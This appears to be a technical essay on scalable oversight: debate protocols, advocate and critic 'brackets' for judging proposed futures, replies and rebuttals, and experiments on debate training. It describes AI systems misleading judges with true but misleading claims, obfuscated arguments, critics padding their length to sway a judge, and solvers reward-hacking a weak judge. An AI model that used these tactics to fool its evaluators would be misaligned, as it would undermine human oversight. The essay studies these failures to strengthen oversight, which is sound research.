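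In both cases, the checker sees a long calculation and ten correct steps. Admitting the warning protects soundness but weakens completeness, and excluding it does the opposite. Admitting it seems better, because "undecided" only leads to further deliberation, while an approved future may be impossible to undo. But a critic trained to lower scores would soon learn to write such a warning about every future, and then no future would pass. The bracket needs a way to tell real warnings from false ones, and the more recent debate protocols offer two ideas.

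### Writing the whole argument out

One approach is doubly-efficient debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, and a person judges only the step that the opponent disputes, as in Alice and Bob's two-move method. If the argument has 100 steps, the person checks one of them, but an honest opponent can always find the error because it can check all 100 in order.

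If solving the problem without a debate takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most about *T* log *T* steps. For *T* of one million, that is about 20 million steps, up to a constant factor. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. In the original theorems on debate, the honest debater needs unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements can grow as a polynomial in *T*.

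Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness for this protocol. Whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", the honest side wins with a fixed probability above one half, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Under further assumptions, this also holds when human judgements vary at random.

The main limitation is length, because every step must be simple enough for a person to judge in principle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument broken into such steps can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the AI itself could follow a short version. Earlier, when a reader suggested that debaters write out their full arguments in advance, Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

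Debate is interactive because the opponent chooses which part of an argument to challenge after seeing it. A bracket has no such step, but each account could come with an appendix with the full working for its claims. The evaluator would read only the account, while a checking model would go through every line of the appendix. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar arrangement for cases where there are enough resources to check every step. Both sides write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human looks for flaws, so no debate is necessary.

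For the city's water supply, the appendix would have 100 steps. A competent checking model would find the error in the false alarm and confirm the real alarm. But it would lack an opponent's incentive to search hard, and no person would look at the disputed step unless the operators arranged it.

### Estimates in place of objections

The other idea is meant for arguments too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the opponent to find the error. In its six-step protocol, one system, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true.

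1. The prover answers "yes" or "no" to the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The operators use these probabilities to draw a random set of true and false subclaims, and work out whether the larger claim would then be true. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is the reverse.
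5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with higher stakes each time.
6. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover's 100 steps form ten groups of ten, and the estimator knows that one step is wrong but not which one. It gives each group a 90% chance of being free of error. When the prover picks a group, the estimator gives each step in it a 99% chance of being right. The person at the end will usually find the step right, so the prover might say that 99% was too low. It would then win 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 points in the other, for an average of zero. Under the rules of the human trials, the opponent would have had to name the wrong step and would have lost 99 times out of 100.

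Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover from gaining much from wrong answers on average. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs grows with 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the groups in practice would have to be smaller than in the example. The theorem does not show that training will find such an estimator. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, the UK AI Security Institute notes that the proof constructs the estimator with an exponential-time algorithm, and suspects that this is unavoidable.

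An honest prover also needs protection from an estimator that is too pessimistic. Suppose all 100 steps are right, but the estimator assumes that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. It then assigns each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion 0%. Even if the prover correctly judges every step to be right, the estimator is off by only one percentage point on whichever step the prover picks.

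To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors depend on one another. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

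For comparison, suppose that 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning that conclusion would take errors in 50 of the 200 favourable studies, or a quarter of them, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For a future that is acceptable only if all twenty of its safeguards hold, *ρ* is 20.

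Stability matters only for completeness. If an argument is unstable, the prover can't reliably gain anything from it even when it is correct, so true conclusions may go unrecognised. The original proof contained an error because it defined stability using the subclaims' conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version uses their overall probabilities.

This protocol depends on interaction throughout, because the estimator responds to the prover's subclaims and the prover then responds to the estimates. Two independent accounts don't allow this exchange. Both the protocol and a bracket are cautious, though, in that an argument whose flaw nobody can locate doesn't lead to approval.

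The idea of stability is also useful without any exchange. If the evaluator is an AI, the operators can delete each claim from the critic's account in turn and have it score the account again. If removing the warning about water raises the score from 30 to 66, the checker knows which claim to focus on. This is much better than checking claims at random, although it doesn't shorten a 100-step calculation.

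Prover-estimator debate leaves out counterarguments and cross-examination, and UK AISI lists restoring them as an open problem. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a prover can therefore give a term different meanings in different subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg", and the protocol won't catch it.

### The assumptions of the debate safety case

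A safety case is a developer's argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and was trained through debate. They argue that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, and that an agent that plays it well gives few wrong answers. Continued training during use is supposed to keep errors rare, and the agent works in a setting where a few errors can't cause a disaster. The case rests on several assumptions, most of which have a counterpart in bracketing.

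| Assumption | In debate | In a bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Debaters don't avoid winning arguments during training to keep training from reinforcing them | The critic doesn't avoid reporting certain kinds of flaw |
| No obfuscated arguments | A debater can't win with an error that neither side can find | The checker can tell a real alarm from a false one |
| Stability | Small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't change the answer | The score doesn't depend on a claim that nobody can settle |
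| Good human input | Judges have no large systematic errors | The evaluator isn't systematically generous |
| Low stakes | A few wrong answers do little harm | Approving a few bad futures does little harm |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee exploration, for example, and a bracket would be much less reliable without it. A critic that never mentions surveillance leaves *L* high for every monitored city, and its reward during training may look normal.

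The low-stakes assumption is the hardest to meet when people approve whole futures. The research agent takes many small actions, and continued training can correct it after a mistake, but a single wrong approval could commit a city, or everyone, to a bad future before any retraining happens. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements, and deciding whether a future deserves approval involves one.

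Their safety case is therefore more relevant to the factual claims in an account than to the verdict, and even for those claims it doesn't fully deal with selective description. Before anyone uses one of the agent's research papers, a checking system debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper might pass if its claims are true but subtly misleading.

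## What a reply would change in the bracket

The best reason to add a reply to a bracket is that some claims are true but misleading. A checker who compares each sentence with the forecast will pass these claims. Until the advocate has made such a claim, a critic may have no reason to mention the fact that would correct the evaluator's impression.

### Facts that matter only as answers

Suppose the advocate of the monitored city can choose from 20 claims that are true but misleading, each with its own short refutation. For example, it is true that the old prison is now a music school, but officers now confine people to their own homes. It is also true that residents vote every year on whether to keep the monitoring, but the system records how each of them votes. The advocate makes one of the 20 claims, and the critic has room for three refutations.

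If the two write independently and the advocate picks its claim at random, the critic refutes it 3 times in 20 (15%). A critic that writes second always does, and needs only one of its three refutations. A longer first account is a poor substitute for a reply. Room for 15 refutations would raise the rate to 75%, and the critic would need room for all 20 to match a reply. Nineteen of those would answer claims the advocate never made, and some would help the advocate, since the critic can't explain what is wrong with the yearly vote without revealing that the vote exists.

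A reply adds nothing when each fact counts for the same amount regardless of what the opponent has said, as in the future with six additive features. A reply can also leave misleading claims unanswered, as when the advocate makes five and the critic can refute only three.

These catch rates assume joint reading, because a reply works only if the same person reads both it and the claim it answers. Under separate reading, the evaluator who sets *U* never sees the critic's text, so *U* stays the same even if the critic happens to refute the right claim. The evaluator who sets *L* sees the refutation but not the claim.

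### What one reply does to each end

Suppose the advocate may answer the critic's account before the evaluator gives the lower score, and the critic may answer the advocate's account before the evaluator gives the upper one. Write *s(c, r)* for the score after an account *c* and a reply *r*. With perfect play, the new ends are

*L′* = min over *c* of max over *r* of *s(c, r)*,

*U′* = max over *d* of min over *r* of *s(d, r)*.

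If the advocate may stay silent, and silence leaves the score unchanged, its best reply to any account *c* the critic could write gives a score of at least *s(c)*, so *L′* can't be lower than *L*. By the same reasoning, the critic's reply can't raise *U*.

An evaluator who knows that the advocate could have replied may treat silence as an admission and lower the score from 20 to 15. The operators can avoid this by telling the evaluator about the chance to reply only if the advocate uses it.

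Replies can only raise *L* and lower *U*, but this can move the ends of the bracket past each other, so replies don't necessarily settle the two sides' differences. Suppose each side has two accounts worth writing, either of which can serve as an opening or a reply, and the score depends only on which pair the evaluator has read.

| | Critic: "Deaths in custody don't count as murders" | Critic: "The system records every vote" |
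|---|---|---|
| Advocate: "Residents vote on the monitoring every year" | 80 | 30 |
| Advocate: "The last murder was eleven years ago" | 40 | 70 |

If the advocate goes first and opens with the vote, the critic will answer with the voting records, for a score of 30. Opening with the murder figure is better for the advocate, because the critic will answer with the deaths in custody and the score will be 40. If the critic goes first, the advocate can get 80 against the deaths in custody or 70 against the voting records, so the critic opens with the voting records and the score is 70.

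The "lower" end, *L′*, is now 70 and the "upper" end, *U′*, is 40. With a threshold of 60, the three-way rule gives contradictory answers, because the lower end is high enough to approve the city and the upper end is low enough to reject it. In the original bracket, the ends could cross only if at least one search had failed, but here they cross even though both systems have played perfectly.

Under these assumptions, *U′* is never higher than *L′*, so the ends of the bracket either meet or cross. When the advocate and the critic both use their safest openings, the score is at least *U′*, because that is the lowest score the advocate's opening can get. It is also at most *L′*, because that is the highest score the advocate can get against the critic's opening.

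If both sides have to write at the same time, neither has a safe choice. The advocate does best to choose the vote with probability 3/8 and the murder figure with probability 5/8, while the critic chooses each of its accounts half the time. The average score is then 55, but half the readings give 70 or 80 and the other half give 30 or 40, so a single joint reading would pass a threshold of 60 half the time.

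The 30-point gap between 40 and 70 measures the advantage of having the last word. The original bracket was meant to measure how easily the choice of account sways the evaluator. In the six-feature future, accounts of three features produced a bracket of [10, 95], and the joint score was 55. Writing second would not change either side's choice there, so the last word gives no advantage, even though the evaluator is very sensitive to framing. Replacing *L* and *U* with *L′* and *U′* therefore loses the original measurement.

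Real evaluators may also respond to the order itself. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports a significant bias towards the second debater when language models took turns debating subjective questions in front of a model judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports an advantage for early speakers in a different setting, where several models discuss a question in sequence and the majority answer wins. The gap between *L′* and *U′* may therefore reflect both the benefit of knowing what the opponent wrote and the benefit of where an account appears in the text.

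Swapping the order of the texts would separate these two effects, but only if the texts do not refer to each other. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments in their simultaneous debates but could not in their sequential ones, because a reply would make no sense before the argument it answers.

### When the advocate speaks last

Letting the advocate reply can undo the bracket's main safety property, which is that a strong advocate can't get a bad future approved. Suppose the critic's account leaves a bad future with an approval score of 40, below the threshold of 60. If the advocate can then reply and approval depends on the new score, the advocate can make one of its 20 misleading claims and raise the score to 65. The critic may have refuted three of those claims in advance, but the advocate has read the critic's account and chooses one of the other 17, so the future is approved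 every time.

A critic that speaks last can mislead in the same way, by raising a complaint the advocate could have answered in a sentence. That may leave a good future undecided or get it rejected, which damages completeness but not soundness.

One way to repair the rule is to approve a future only if its score reaches the threshold in both orders, reject it only if its score falls short in both, and otherwise leave it undecided. The monitored city, with scores of 40 and 70, stays undecided. Under the assumptions of the matrix, the score with the critic last is never higher than the other, so approval depends on that score alone.

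This rule can approve more good futures than the original bracket, because a complaint with a good answer no longer blocks them. But it also makes the critic's job harder. Besides finding one serious flaw and describing it vividly, the critic now has to refute, in one reply, whatever the advocate has said to excuse it.

### Two arguments and five aspects

In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) calculated how much a reply is worth in a very small debate. There are two possible outcomes, and each of five aspects favours one of them. The listener wants the outcome that most aspects favour, but has time to hear only two arguments. Each debater knows all five aspects, always wants its own side to win, and can point only to aspects that actually favour that side.

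There are 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the decision rule that gives the wrong outcome in the fewest of them.

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes in 32 situations |
|---|---|
| One debater makes two arguments | 4 |
| Each debater makes one argument, at the same time | 5 |
| One debater makes an argument, then the other answers | 3 |

Two independent arguments do worse than two from a single speaker. In the best simultaneous debate, ten situations come down to a guessing game that the wrong side wins half the time, for an expected five mistakes. Letting one side see the other's argument removes the guessing.

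The best sequential rule is odd because it accepts only certain answers to each argument. If the first debater points to aspect 1, the second wins only by pointing to aspect 2, and if the first points to aspect 3, the second wins only by pointing to aspect 4. Aspects 1 and 3 therefore don't answer each other, even though all five aspects are equally important. By prescribing the answer, the listener learns about a second aspect even when the second debater doesn't point to it.

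People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a public debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. Their opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok, and the students had to answer with an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Another 62 students had an opponent who cited Amsterdam instead, and 78% of them chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that anyone who answers Bangkok with a city other than Manila seems to admit that education has got worse in Manila too.

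In a bracket, a reply can also give the evaluator information by what it leaves unchallenged. A critic that writes first may omit the yearly vote for lack of room. But if the critic has read the advocate's claim about the vote and responds with a complaint about taxes, the evaluator has some reason to think the vote is genuine. The strength of that reason depends on how well the critic searches for refutations.

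However, the advantage of replies in the model depends on the listener's rule. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a listener who expects each debater to raise the first aspect in its favour, counting from the opponent's last argument, and who infers that any aspects skipped do not favour that debater. That listener makes seven mistakes. A listener who requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city from elsewhere with another from elsewhere, also makes seven. A listener who hears only one speaker, and requires two cities from the same group, makes only four. An evaluator who gives whatever approval feels right may therefore do worse with a reply than without one.

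If the debaters may make false claims, a two-move debate can avoid mistakes altogether. One debater lists three aspects that it says favour its side, and the other wins if it can show that one of them does not. Suppose only two aspects really favour the first debater, so it has to add a false one. An opponent who has seen the list can always expose the false one, while an opponent who has to guess without seeing the list will name it only a third of the time if the first debater picked it at random.

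### Models in which replies add nothing

Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, reach much less favourable conclusions about replies. In their model, senders choose tests instead of arguments. A test may show the decision maker anything from nothing to the complete truth, and the sender doesn't know the result in advance. When senders move in turn, each sees the tests that earlier senders chose.

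In this model, moving in turn never produces a more informative result than moving at the same time, and it generally produces a less informative one when there are only two possible states of the world. An early sender may hold something back because a later sender would respond by revealing even more, whereas senders who move at the same time can't provoke a response. Similarly, Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, find that when senders disclose facts, simultaneous disclosure allows everything to come out but sequential disclosure generally does not.

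Li and Norman's comparison assumes that senders don't randomise and can link their tests to each other's in any way they like. Without those assumptions, they can construct cases in which senders reveal more by moving in turn.

Extra rounds don't help much either. If a sender speaks twice, Li and Norman can delete its earlier turn without changing which beliefs are stable, meaning that no sender wants to add anything, because the sender can say in its last turn whatever it might have said earlier. The only exception is that the first speaker may gain from a second turn, because it can choose among several stable outcomes.

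For an advocate and a critic with directly opposed interests, the order of moves may not matter. Suppose an evaluator approves a future if it is at least 60% likely to be good, and currently puts the probability at exactly 60%. The evaluator would approve now, but would approve only 60% of the time if the full truth were revealed, so the critic wants it revealed. At 30%, the evaluator would reject now but approve 30% of the time if the full truth were revealed, so the advocate wants it revealed. At every probability short of certainty, one side gains from full disclosure. Everything is then revealed, as in the disclosure models, and Li and Norman prove that this holds whatever the order of moves. Wu (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, similarly shows that a zero-sum contest always has an equilibrium in which the truth is revealed.

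These results conflict with Glazer and Rubinstein's less than they seem to. Li and Norman point out that their model puts no limit on how much a single argument can convey, so senders can say everything in one turn. Li and Norman think such limits, or differences in what the senders know, are needed to explain why courts allow several rounds of argument. Similarly, a critic facing the 20 misleading claims needs a reply if there is room for only three refutations, but not if there is room for all 20.

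Accounts in a bracket are short, so Glazer and Rubinstein's model is the closer match. It supports allowing replies only when the evaluator applies a well-chosen rule, but the bracket's evaluator just gives a score.

### Arguing until nothing changes

A single reply always leaves somebody with the last word. *AI safety via market making*, a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes a procedure with two models and a human that continues until there is nothing left to say.

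1. The first model predicts what the human will think about a question at the end of the procedure.
2. The second model, the adversary, writes whatever would move the human furthest from that prediction, in either direction.
3. The first model reads this and predicts again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing.

The name comes from an analogy with betting markets. In the analogy, the first model sets a price, and the adversary profits by producing news that moves that price. After training, the operators keep the first model and discard the adversary.

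For the monitored city, the prediction might start at 50. It rises to 72 when the adversary mentions the yearly vote, drops to 35 after the argument that the system records each vote, and rises to 44 after the argument that a court seals these records. If no further argument moves the prediction by more than a point, the procedure ends there. A well-trained model would have predicted close to 44 from the beginning, because it would have expected the whole sequence.

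The adversary acts as advocate and critic in turn, and it can answer its own misleading claims when that would move the prediction. Hubinger argues that the result should be close to the outcome of a debate, except that it reflects every persuasive argument, whereas a debate includes only arguments for the two debaters' positions.

The adversary must care only about the effect of its next statement. If it planned ahead, it could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. The procedure also might not end, because for every score the evaluator gives, there may be an argument that would change it. Even if the score stops changing, it may be wrong.

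According to a reply under the essay, market making is less efficient than debate. In market making, the human has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments on the page, whereas a debate judge only has to settle the one point the debaters have reached, so a debate of the same length could settle much larger questions.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a version in which two copies of one language model play the predictor and the adversary, with no human involved. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, the predictor's final answers were more accurate than its first ones by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models, but GPT-OSS-20B got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues did not examine adversaries that try to deceive, which is the case that matters most for a bracket.

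Their stopping rule would also be too loose for approving a future. It ends the exchange once the last three predictions lie within 0.2 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, or after ten judgements. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is a range of 20 points, so predictions of 50, 60 and 70 would end the exchange even though they are still rising and the last has just passed a threshold of 60.

### Ways to combine a bracket with replies

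The simplest way to combine the two methods is to record *L* and *U* before collecting replies. One evaluator reads the critic's account, gives a score, reads the advocate's reply and gives a second score. Another evaluator does the same with the advocate's account and the critic's reply. The first scores still show how sensitive the verdict is to selective description, and the second scores show how much of each account's effect remains after a reply.

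The monitored city starts with a bracket of [20, 85]. Suppose the advocate's reply raises the 20 to 45, and the critic's reply lowers the 85 to 35. Both new scores fall short of 60, even the one where the advocate has the last word, so people can drop a plan that the bracket alone would have left undecided.

A critic rewarded only for a low first score will choose the most alarming complaint, even if it has an easy answer. If the reward depends on the second score, the critic will choose a less alarming complaint that has no answer, and *L* will no longer be the lowest score that a truthful account could produce, so operators who want both measurements probably need two critics.

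To save effort, the operators could hold a debate only when the bracket straddles the threshold. This makes more sense than going by width, because a bracket of [62, 95] is wide but already leads to approval, while [58, 61] is narrow and leaves the future undecided. However, a critic that overlooks a serious flaw can leave *L* above the threshold, and then no debate will take place. Holding debates on a random sample of approved futures, with a different model as critic, would catch some of these cases.

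The bracket would have withheld every approval that such a debate adds. Suppose 100 futures are undecided, 30 of them are good, and a debate gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Debate would then approve 24 good futures and 14 bad ones, so more than a third of the new approvals would be mistakes. Requiring a future to win two debates would reduce the approvals to about 19 good futures and 3 bad ones if the errors were independent, but two debates before the same judge would share many of their errors.

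After reading both accounts together, the evaluator could also ask each side one question. A question about a random sentence will usually miss the misleading one, so it is better to ask the critic which sentence in the advocate's account is the most misleading, and why. In effect, this lets the critic reply to the advocate. The evaluator can ask the advocate the same question about the critic's account, and have both answer at the same time so that neither gets the last word.

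*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) runs whole debates this way, like the variant with simultaneous statements that Irving and colleagues considered. Anything new in the final round still goes unanswered. One precaution is to ban new evidence from rebuttals, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) does. In a bracket, that rule would also exclude most useful refutations, since a refutation such as "the system records every vote" is itself a new fact. A milder rule would allow a new fact only if it answers a specific sentence in the opponent's account.

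A more flexible design lets the judge decide the number of replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. The two debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, then took turns. In each round, the judge could ask questions, had to state how likely each answer was, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. If that probability was 80%, another round had to raise it to about 83% to make up for the penalty.

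The judges often stopped too soon. Of the debates they got wrong, 25% had ended after a single round, and 8% had ended just after the judge switched answers, before anyone could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

In a bracket with replies, the equivalent rule would give the other side a turn whenever a statement moves the score across the threshold. An advocate could then no longer win approval with a misleading claim in its final reply, because the critic would get another turn. The operators would need to limit the number of turns, and if the score is still crossing the threshold when the turns run out, the future should stay undecided.

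## What experiments show about rebuttal rounds

The closest comparison of replies with independent accounts comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). In its experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could read only their speeches, in which markers showed whether each quotation came from the story. Both debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the experimenters had trained on human judges' verdicts.

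### Three kinds of consultancy

In each debate, both sides wrote an opening without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech, which could include rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues compared these debates with three forms of consultancy, a baseline in which a system argues for an assigned answer and never sees an opponent's speech. In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's case, which defends the wrong answer half the time. In ensembled consultancy, a consultant argues for each answer, the judge reads the two cases separately, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict.

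| Procedure | Counterpart in bracketing | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One account alone | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Separate reading | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Joint reading | 75% |
| Debate | Joint reading with replies | 77% |

Each figure is an average over versions of the debater or consultant from different stages of training. The match with separate reading is loose, because averaging removes the gap between the two scores, which a bracket is meant to measure. Still, most of the nine-point difference between a lone consultant and a debate comes from hearing both sides and then from seeing them next to each other, and only the last two points could be due to replies.

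Even those two points probably have another cause. The debaters had trained against an opponent, whereas the consultants had trained alone, so the last two rows of the table differ in training as well as in rebuttal. To separate the two effects, Arnesen and colleagues trained new models for debates in which each side gives one speech and neither can reply. Judges were as accurate after these debates as after the longer ones. A one-speech debate also gives the judge the same kind of transcript as double consultancy, so any difference between the two formats must come from training. In the second half of training, judges did better with every debater than with any consultant, although the lead over the final consultant was not statistically significant.

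Debate's small advantage over double consultancy was mostly on hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues called a question hard if an early version of the debater chose to defend the wrong answer. On those questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 62.0% after double consultancy. On easier questions, the figures were 82.5% and 82.2%.

### What the systems learned without an opponent

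Training made both debaters and consultants more persuasive, but only debate training clearly improved the judge's accuracy. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. With consultancy training, the share of the time the judge believed the consultants rose from 36% to 50%, with no clear change in accuracy.

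By the end of training, the debaters also quoted nearly twice as much of the story as at the start, while the consultants seem to have quoted less. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of what they quoted had already appeared in their first. When Arnesen and colleagues brought in a different judge, GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultants was 0.51, apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

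This is a concern for bracketing with separate reading, because an advocate rewarded for *U* alone is in much the same position as a consultant. The operators could train the advocate and the critic under joint reading, so that weak evidence looks weak next to the opponent's, and then score their accounts separately. This would need no replies. But the critic would no longer be looking for the account that lowers *L* the most, so the bracket might be too narrow.

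Before its extra training, the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge that agrees this often can be right in at most 78% of cases, even if it always believes a truthful consultant. An evaluator like this would side with whichever account it was reading, the critic's or the advocate's, so the bracket would be very wide. Many good futures would stay undecided, but the evaluator's tendency to agree would not get a bad one approved.

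Arnesen and colleagues give two possible reasons why replies added so little. Either the debaters failed to refute each other, or the judge gained nothing from reading refutations. If the debaters failed, the result is weak evidence about bigger models, since an 8B model from 2024 may have been bad at rebuttal.

### Earlier trials

Results from before 2024 were mixed. In two experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people a short time to look at a story, then showed them arguments for two answers. The arguments did not make people more accurate, whether each side had one turn or two. A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result using human debaters and a flexible number of rounds. Judges who could not read the story were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The consultants also answered the judge's questions, so questions alone can't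 explain the difference. But no judge read two sides that never replied to each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much the replies contributed.

Two papers from 2024 varied the number of turns in debates between language models, and as Arnesen and colleagues point out, neither found that judges were more accurate after several rounds than after one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories that the judge could not see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything and debate helped much less.

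*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to joint reading, without any debate. People who checked factual claims with the help of a model's explanation tended to trust it even when it was wrong. Giving them one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this misplaced trust, but they were still not significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine.

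### Solution, critique and rebuttal

The most informative evidence on replies comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), which studied what happens when a model trains on another model's approval. The danger is reward hacking, where the model in training finds ways to win the judge's approval without doing the task any better. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a weaker model that was not itself trained, and it had to decide whether the final answer was correct. The researchers knew the answers but did not use them to set the rewards.

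They compared three procedures:

1. The solver writes a solution, and the judge reads it.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique. The judge reads both.
3. The solver also writes a rebuttal of the critique, and the judge reads all three texts.

The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

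When the judge saw only the solution, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell. Adding a critique largely prevented this. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap. In preliminary experiments, adding a rebuttal did not help further. Kenton and colleagues explain that the critique had already kept the judge reliable, which left little for the rebuttal to improve.

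The rebuttal did help when the judge was weakened. This judge had no hidden reasoning, had to answer in fewer than fifty words, and could hardly solve the problems itself. It stayed most reliable when it saw the solution, critique and rebuttal, less reliable with the solution and critique, and least reliable with the solution alone. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal reached almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and only a critique.

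Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 70 of those but also 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, but the coefficient is only about 0.4 because the judge accepts most of the wrong answers. The coefficient combines failures of soundness and completeness in one number, so it doesn't show which kind the rebuttal reduced.

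The critics' behaviour suggests that the rebuttal may have helped completeness in particular. Critics of the weakened judge's solvers often claimed flaws that did not exist. These claims easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the solver could reply. Giving the solver the last word could instead have let it talk the judge into accepting wrong answers. The judge became more reliable overall in this experiment, although both sides still relied heavily on emphasis and bluff, which was not what Kenton and colleagues had hoped for.

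The judge's reliability is a more useful guide for bracketing than the solver's accuracy, because a solver under criticism can learn to write better solutions, while an advocate can't improve a future that somebody else has designed.

### What the critic needed

The critique worked only when its length was limited. When the critic could write as much as it liked, its texts grew longer, their length impressed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all stopped this, with similar results. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also regret the limits, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Accounts in a bracket already have a length limit, and the risk of such exploitation is a second reason to keep it.

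The critic's instructions mattered much less than its reward. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest it was correct. Training led both critics to find fault with nearly everything. Telling a critic to be fair is therefore unlikely to restrain it if its reward depends on a low score.

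Finding an error and convincing the judge of it were also separate skills. In one test, Kenton and colleagues held the solver fixed and used the true answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. This matters for soundness in a bracket because a critic can identify exactly what is wrong with a future but fail to convince the judge, leaving *L* above the threshold.

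The critic also had to train alongside the solver. Preliminary versions with a fixed critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than versions with no critic. A solver may soon learn to satisfy a critic that cannot adapt, and an advocate or a designer of futures could presumably do the same.

Comparing two solutions did not make up for the lack of a critic. In a preliminary test without critiques, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem than when it assessed one at a time, because the judge's preferences often had little to do with correctness. This agrees with the experiments in which a change of style swayed direct comparisons more than separate scores. The test doesn't show how comparisons would work if a critic had commented on both solutions.

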